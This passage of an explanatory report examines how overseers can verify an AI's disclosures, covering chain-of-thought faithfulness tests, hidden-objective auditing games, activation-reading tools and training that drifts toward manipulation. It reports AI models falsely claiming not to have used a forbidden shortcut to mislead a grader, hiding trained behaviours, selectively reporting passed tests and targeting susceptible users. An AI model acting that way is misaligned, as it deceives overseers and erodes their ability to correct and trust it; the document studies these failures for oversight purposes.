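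Forer thought that a profile deserves confidence only if it makes varied predictions that differ between people. An AI that tells every overseer they have the same habit will often be right if the habit is common. A harder test is to have it name the overseers who don't have the habit. If five out of ten don't, someone picking five at random would name the right five once in 252 attempts on average.

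### What the records can't show

The log may contain too few relevant decisions to show whether a weakness is real. A weakness that affects one decision in 1,000 has about a 67% chance of never appearing in 400 decisions. Or suppose the AI says that the overseer will approve almost anything during an outage, and the log contains two outages, with a change approved in both. That is weak evidence, because someone who approves half of all changes would approve both a quarter of the time.

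The log can also miss weaknesses, because it only records how the overseer responded to messages that some AI has already sent, perhaps a less capable one. A more persuasive AI would have its greatest advantage with arguments nobody has tried on the overseer. Realistic drills, such as a fake outage with an unsafe change in the queue, could cover some of these cases, but only the ones somebody thinks of.

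The log also includes only the outcomes people discover. If they discover just 10% of unsafe changes, the 26 unsafe approvals after accurate runs would appear as two or three, compared with one or two at the usual rate. That difference is too small for anyone to see the harm the habit does. Rejected changes never go into use, so an overseer who is too strict can easily go unnoticed in the log.

Finally, the check tests only the weaknesses the AI mentions. An AI could disclose a real but minor weakness, let the overseer confirm it, and omit the one it relies on. Like the useless hint in Maier's experiment, the confirmed weakness would give the overseer a satisfying explanation of where they go wrong.

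### Does knowing about a weakness reduce it?

Knowing about a bias doesn't reliably help people correct it. Explaining hindsight bias did little to reduce it. Pronin and colleagues measured whether people admitted a bias, not whether they then corrected it, but they remark from their own experience that admitting you underestimate how long tasks take doesn't seem to stop you doing it again.

Personal feedback may change how people feel more than how well they judge themselves. In *Discrepancy between performance and feedback affects mathematics student teachers' self-efficacy*, researchers gave student teachers feedback that was better or worse than their real performance. The students accepted the overly positive feedback more readily. The feedback affected their confidence in their abilities, but not how accurately they assessed themselves.

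Enke's number task is the encouraging case, because a prompt at the moment of decision led most people to correct fully. Reminding our overseer, on the fourth proposal, to grade its risk before reading the AI's message would resemble that prompt more than a general statement about the overseer's character would.

To test whether the disclosure worked, a company could measure the 20-point gap again afterward. To reliably detect a drop to 10 points, it would need about 1,750 decisions in each period, before and after, or 35 mornings of 50 proposals. It would also have to count the safe changes the overseer now rejects, because someone who has just learned that they approve too readily may approve less of everything.

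## Who can check that an AI's disclosure is true?

The overseer can check a claim about their own habits against a log of their decisions. Most other disclosures concern the AI's instructions, training or reasoning, and somebody else keeps those records. The developer, which trained the AI, has some, and the deployer, the company that puts the AI to work, has others. Often the company that makes a disclosure is the only one that could confirm it.

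### The record behind each disclosure

| Disclosure | Record that could confirm it | Who has the record | How the disclosure could be false without anyone lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The deployer's instructions to the AI | The deployer | Training gave the AI an aim that the instructions don't mention |
| Technique | Logs of the AI's tests and drafts, and its written reasoning | The deployer or the developer | The reasoning leaves out what drove the choice |
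| Stake | Contracts, and the developer's training rewards and examples | The deployer has the contracts, and the developer has the rest | The training rewarded something the developer didn't notice |
| Listener model | Memory files, and the AI's activations | The deployer has the files, but reading activations takes access to the model itself | The AI infers more about the listener than the file contains |

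An AI's instructions are the easiest record to check. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could quote their bot's actual instructions on the card because they ran the bot themselves. They point out that a real campaign's disclosure depends on what the campaign chooses to report, so they want such disclosures to be binding and auditable. An auditor could compare the published instructions with the ones the campaign's server sends to the AI.

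Even an exact quotation of an AI's instructions can omit the aim that matters. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained language models to have hidden behaviours, such as giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. These models' instructions contained an invented name and maker for the model but nothing about the behaviour, which came entirely from training.

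Logs work well for checking disclosures about techniques that leave a trace. If the AI can run tests only on a system that records them, an overseer can use the log to confirm that the AI ran 60 tests on the file-access change and reported only the 40 that passed. The overseer can use this information without knowing why the AI chose those 40.

Training records are harder to interpret, even for the developer. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or other languages. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) attributes this to faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. Until researchers found those examples, Anthropic could have said in good faith that it had trained the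 model to answer in the user's language.

Outside reviewers may see much less than the full records. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, and they expect different terms in future. Reviewers who see only a company's report can judge whether its argument is coherent, but they can't find evidence the company left out.

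### Does an AI's written reasoning give its real reasons?

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that text recorded everything that shaped the answer, a developer could read it to find out which techniques the AI uses and why. Researchers test whether it does by adding a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it.

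In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Young repeated the test on 12 openly available models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. In their reasoning, the models mentioned hints that invited them to defer to somebody's opinion, the kind closest to pleasing an overseer, 53.9% of the time.

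A model's final answer is much less informative than its reasoning. Using a simple keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their answers. An overseer who sees only the AI's message would miss most of what its developer could read in the reasoning.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, in which case the hint test would wrongly count it as unfaithful. The opposite error is also possible, because a model may mention the hint in a last check of its answer although the hint played no part in reaching it. The results also depend on the scoring method. When Young scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by as much as 12.9 points.

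A newer test is closer to our overseer's problem because it checks whether models mention that they are tailoring an answer to the user. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 openly available models for help with matters such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The models could learn the user's leanings from a profile, emails, chat messages, notes or browsing history, which came either in the user's message or through a software tool, as when an AI looks something up.

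All 15 models were less likely to record a decision to tailor their answer when the same material came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They were also less likely to record it when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated it. An AI that works with an overseer every day would learn about that person in these ways, from stored files and past exchanges. Some answers may have matched the user's preference by coincidence, leaving the models nothing to admit, but coincidence doesn't easily explain why identical text led to fewer admissions when it came from a tool.

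Asking the models to be open about their sources was not a reliable fix. Gema and colleagues told them to attribute every relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap between the two routes for seven models and widened it for four. For four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because the models more often tailored answers to material in the user's message without recording it.

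A second AI that read the transcripts did only moderately well at spotting the tailoring. Given one tailored answer and one other answer, it rated the tailored one as more suspicious about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Letting it also read the reasoning raised this by one or two percentage points when the preference was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the preference came from a tool.

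Written reasoning may be getting less reliable as a record of how models reason as they improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If an AI's reasoning mentions choosing an argument to suit the overseer, that is good evidence of tailoring, but the overseer learns little if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

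### Searching for an aim that somebody planted

An auditor with access to the model can look for aims that no document mentions. To test how well this works, researchers give a model a secret aim and ask people or AI agents to find it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early version of this game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), using a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford research paper, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by reward models, the programs that score an AI's answers during training. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to answers that advised people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it did so. The result resembles an AI that has learned what its overseers approve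 of, except that this model learned to satisfy a program.

Three of four human teams found the aim. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, their success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without those samples failed.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the game thousands of times. They gave 14 hidden behaviours to versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and trained the models not to admit to them. The agent questioned each model, then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a third game, in which an AI agent investigated Marks's model without the model's training data.

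| Who searched | What they could use | How often they found the hidden aim or behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Teams of people, Marks's model | Various tools, with training data | 3 of 3 teams |
| A team of people, Marks's model | Various tools, without training data | 0 of 1 |
| AI agent, Sheshadri's models | Conversation only | 35.5% of runs |
| AI agent, Sheshadri's models | Conversation and the best extra tool | 58.0% |
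| AI agent, the hardest of Sheshadri's models | Conversation and extra tools | 22.2% on average |
| AI agent, Marks's model | A tool that turns activations into text, without training data | 12–15% |
| AI agent, Marks's model | Other tools, without training data | Under 3% |

Real audits could be harder than these games. The agent knew that there was something to find, and when it made ten guesses, a judge who knew the answer picked out the right one. No judge could do that for an AI whose aims are unknown. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that a behaviour planted by brief extra training may be easier to find than one that emerged gradually. But their agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable investigator might make better use of the same tools.

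An audit that finds nothing gives limited reassurance. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI has a hidden aim. If an audit that would detect such an aim 58% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4.5%. If an audit that would detect it only 22% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 8%.

Admissions can mislead auditors too. One of the tools altered the models' activations to make them more honest, and agents with this tool succeeded less often (22.3%) than agents that only talked to the models (35.5%). The altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agents spent their time investigating them. An overseer could likewise be misled by an AI that confesses to a bias it doesn't have.

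Audits can also miss a behaviour that appears only with certain people. The agent seldom found the favouritism by talking to the model that praised Anthropic's researchers, because the model treated everyone else normally. The agent did much better with a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model wrote users who worked at Anthropic, so the agent could imitate them, and it then found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. An audit of our overseer's AI should therefore include conversations that appear to come from its overseer.

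Checking an AI's disclosure mostly depends on the developer's cooperation. An outsider can talk to a released model, but needs the developer's help to search its training data. Reading the model's activations also takes the developer's help, unless the developer has published its weights.

### Reading the AI's internal activity

The most direct way to check a listener model would be to read it from the AI's activations. The dashboard described earlier did this for a few fixed traits, such as age and education. The system that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built at Anthropic instead writes an open-ended description of an activation and tests the description by rebuilding the activation from it.

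Descriptions of a model's activations can mention things the model never wrote down. In one training task, the model Claude Mythos Preview had to avoid a shortcut called a macro. It used one anyway and added a line to its work claiming that it hadn't. Its written output gave no reason, but the descriptions mentioned a grader and described the line as a way to mislead the grader.

In a simpler experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, while its instructions hinted that even numbers would earn a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, turned the edited text back into an activation and put the difference into the model. The model gave odd numbers more often, so that part of the description matched something that affected its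 answer. This is stronger evidence than a description merely sounding plausible.

The descriptions also contain many false statements. When the researchers checked claims about the text the model was reading, broad themes were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred across several neighbouring words were more reliable. The researchers couldn't check claims about the model's thinking this way, because nobody can look up what it was really thinking. A description might state that the AI expects the overseer to give a list of passed tests nearly three times its proper weight. Such a specific claim is likelier to be wrong, and researchers can't check it against a text because it is about the model's thinking.

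The method is also limited by the computation it needs. The system writes hundreds of words or word fragments for each activation it reads, and Anthropic says this makes running it on every part of a long transcript impractical.

Lindsey's December 2026 update for Anthropic's interpretability team reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. The team has also turned away from its earlier goal of fully explaining how a model works. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Google DeepMind's team did the same a year earlier. Without a full explanation of the model, an auditor may find a belief that the AI failed to disclose, but can't confirm that there are no others.

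### Influence that nobody planned

In the cases so far, the AI has had an aim or a belief that somebody could in principle find. Carroll, Chan and colleagues distinguish incentive from intent. An AI has an incentive to influence people if doing so would earn it more reward in training. It has intent if it behaves as though it predicts how its actions will affect people and chooses them for those effects. An incentive can shape an AI's behaviour even if the AI has no such intent.

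Suppose the overseer's AI at first writes full reports that show which changes are safe, except that one report in 100, by chance, lists only the tests that passed. At the approval rates given earlier, the overseer approves 30 of every 100 proposals with full reports and 60 of every 100 with selective ones. The developer trains each new version of the AI to imitate the messages that won approval. Because selective reports are approved twice as often, their odds double with every version. They make up 56% of the reports after seven versions and 91% after ten.

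No version needs to know that selective reports work better or that overseers give passed tests too much weight. If the overseer asked the tenth version whether it had any intent or any model of them, it could truthfully say no. Yet the overseer now approves about 57 of every 100 proposals, including 30 that are unsafe.

Training can produce influence that targets particular people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on the approval of simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive those users. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to pick them out while behaving properly with the rest. Additional safety training helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't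 measure how often this happens in real products.

Later work suggests that written reasoning won't reveal such habits. According to Young, Chen and colleagues trained a model in settings where using a hint earned more reward. The model came to use the hints more, but mentioned them in its reasoning less than 2% of the time. Smith and colleagues add that training on people's preferences can reward agreeable answers without any malicious instruction, and that users may mistake those answers for helpful advice.

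The absence of a written plan doesn't prove that there was no plan, as the grader in the macro case shows. An overseer usually can't tell an AI that has no plan from one that never writes its plan down. The developer can make two disclosures that are useful in both cases.

The developer can disclose the selection process, which it has on record. In the example above, it could say, "We trained ten versions of this AI to imitate the messages reviewers approved. We did not check whether the changes they approved were safe." The overseer would then know that the messages have drifted toward whatever wins approval. If the developer had rewarded only the messages that led to approval of changes later found safe, selective reports would have been rewarded 27 times in 100 and full reports 30 times, so the selective ones would have slowly disappeared. Two developers could therefore both truthfully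 say that they trained their AI on reviewers' decisions, even though one had trained it to mislead reviewers, so the overseer needs to know exactly which messages counted as successes.

The other is the measured effect of the messages. For a random half of its proposals, the company could send the overseer a full list of test results instead of the AI's message, and later check all the approved changes thoroughly. With the tenth version, it would find that the overseer approved about 57 of every 100 proposals sent with the AI's messages, 30 of them unsafe, and 30 of every 100 sent with the full lists, none of them unsafe. The whole difference is the effect of the messages, whatever produced it.

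If reviewers also record how likely they think each change is to be safe, the overseer can use such a measurement to set a calibrated discount, like the earlier 25 points for a selective report. Neither the AI nor the company has to explain why reviewers go wrong. To estimate within 5 points the share of changes with selective reports that prove safe, the company would need to check about 400 of them.

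But an average could be badly wrong for a particular reviewer. Suppose an AI leads 20 out of 1,000 reviewers to approve 50 more changes in every 100, as the models that Williams and colleagues trained might, and has no effect on the others. The average increase would be only 1 in 100. The company should therefore report the effect for each reviewer. With 400 decisions per person, half with the AI's messages and half without, an effect of 50 points would be easy to detect. If a reviewer has made too few decisions, the next best figure comes from people who do similar work and have made similar mistakes.

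Outsiders can check a measured effect more easily than a claim about what the AI thinks. They need to send its messages to reviewers and find out which changes were safe, but they don't need its activations or training data. They should measure the effect during ordinary work if they can, because an AI might behave differently in a test. Descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations suggested that it suspected a test on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

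The measurement also goes out of date as training continues. At the seventh version, the company would have found about 19 unsafe approvals per 100 proposals. Three versions later there were 30, so an overseer still relying on the earlier figure would expect too few.
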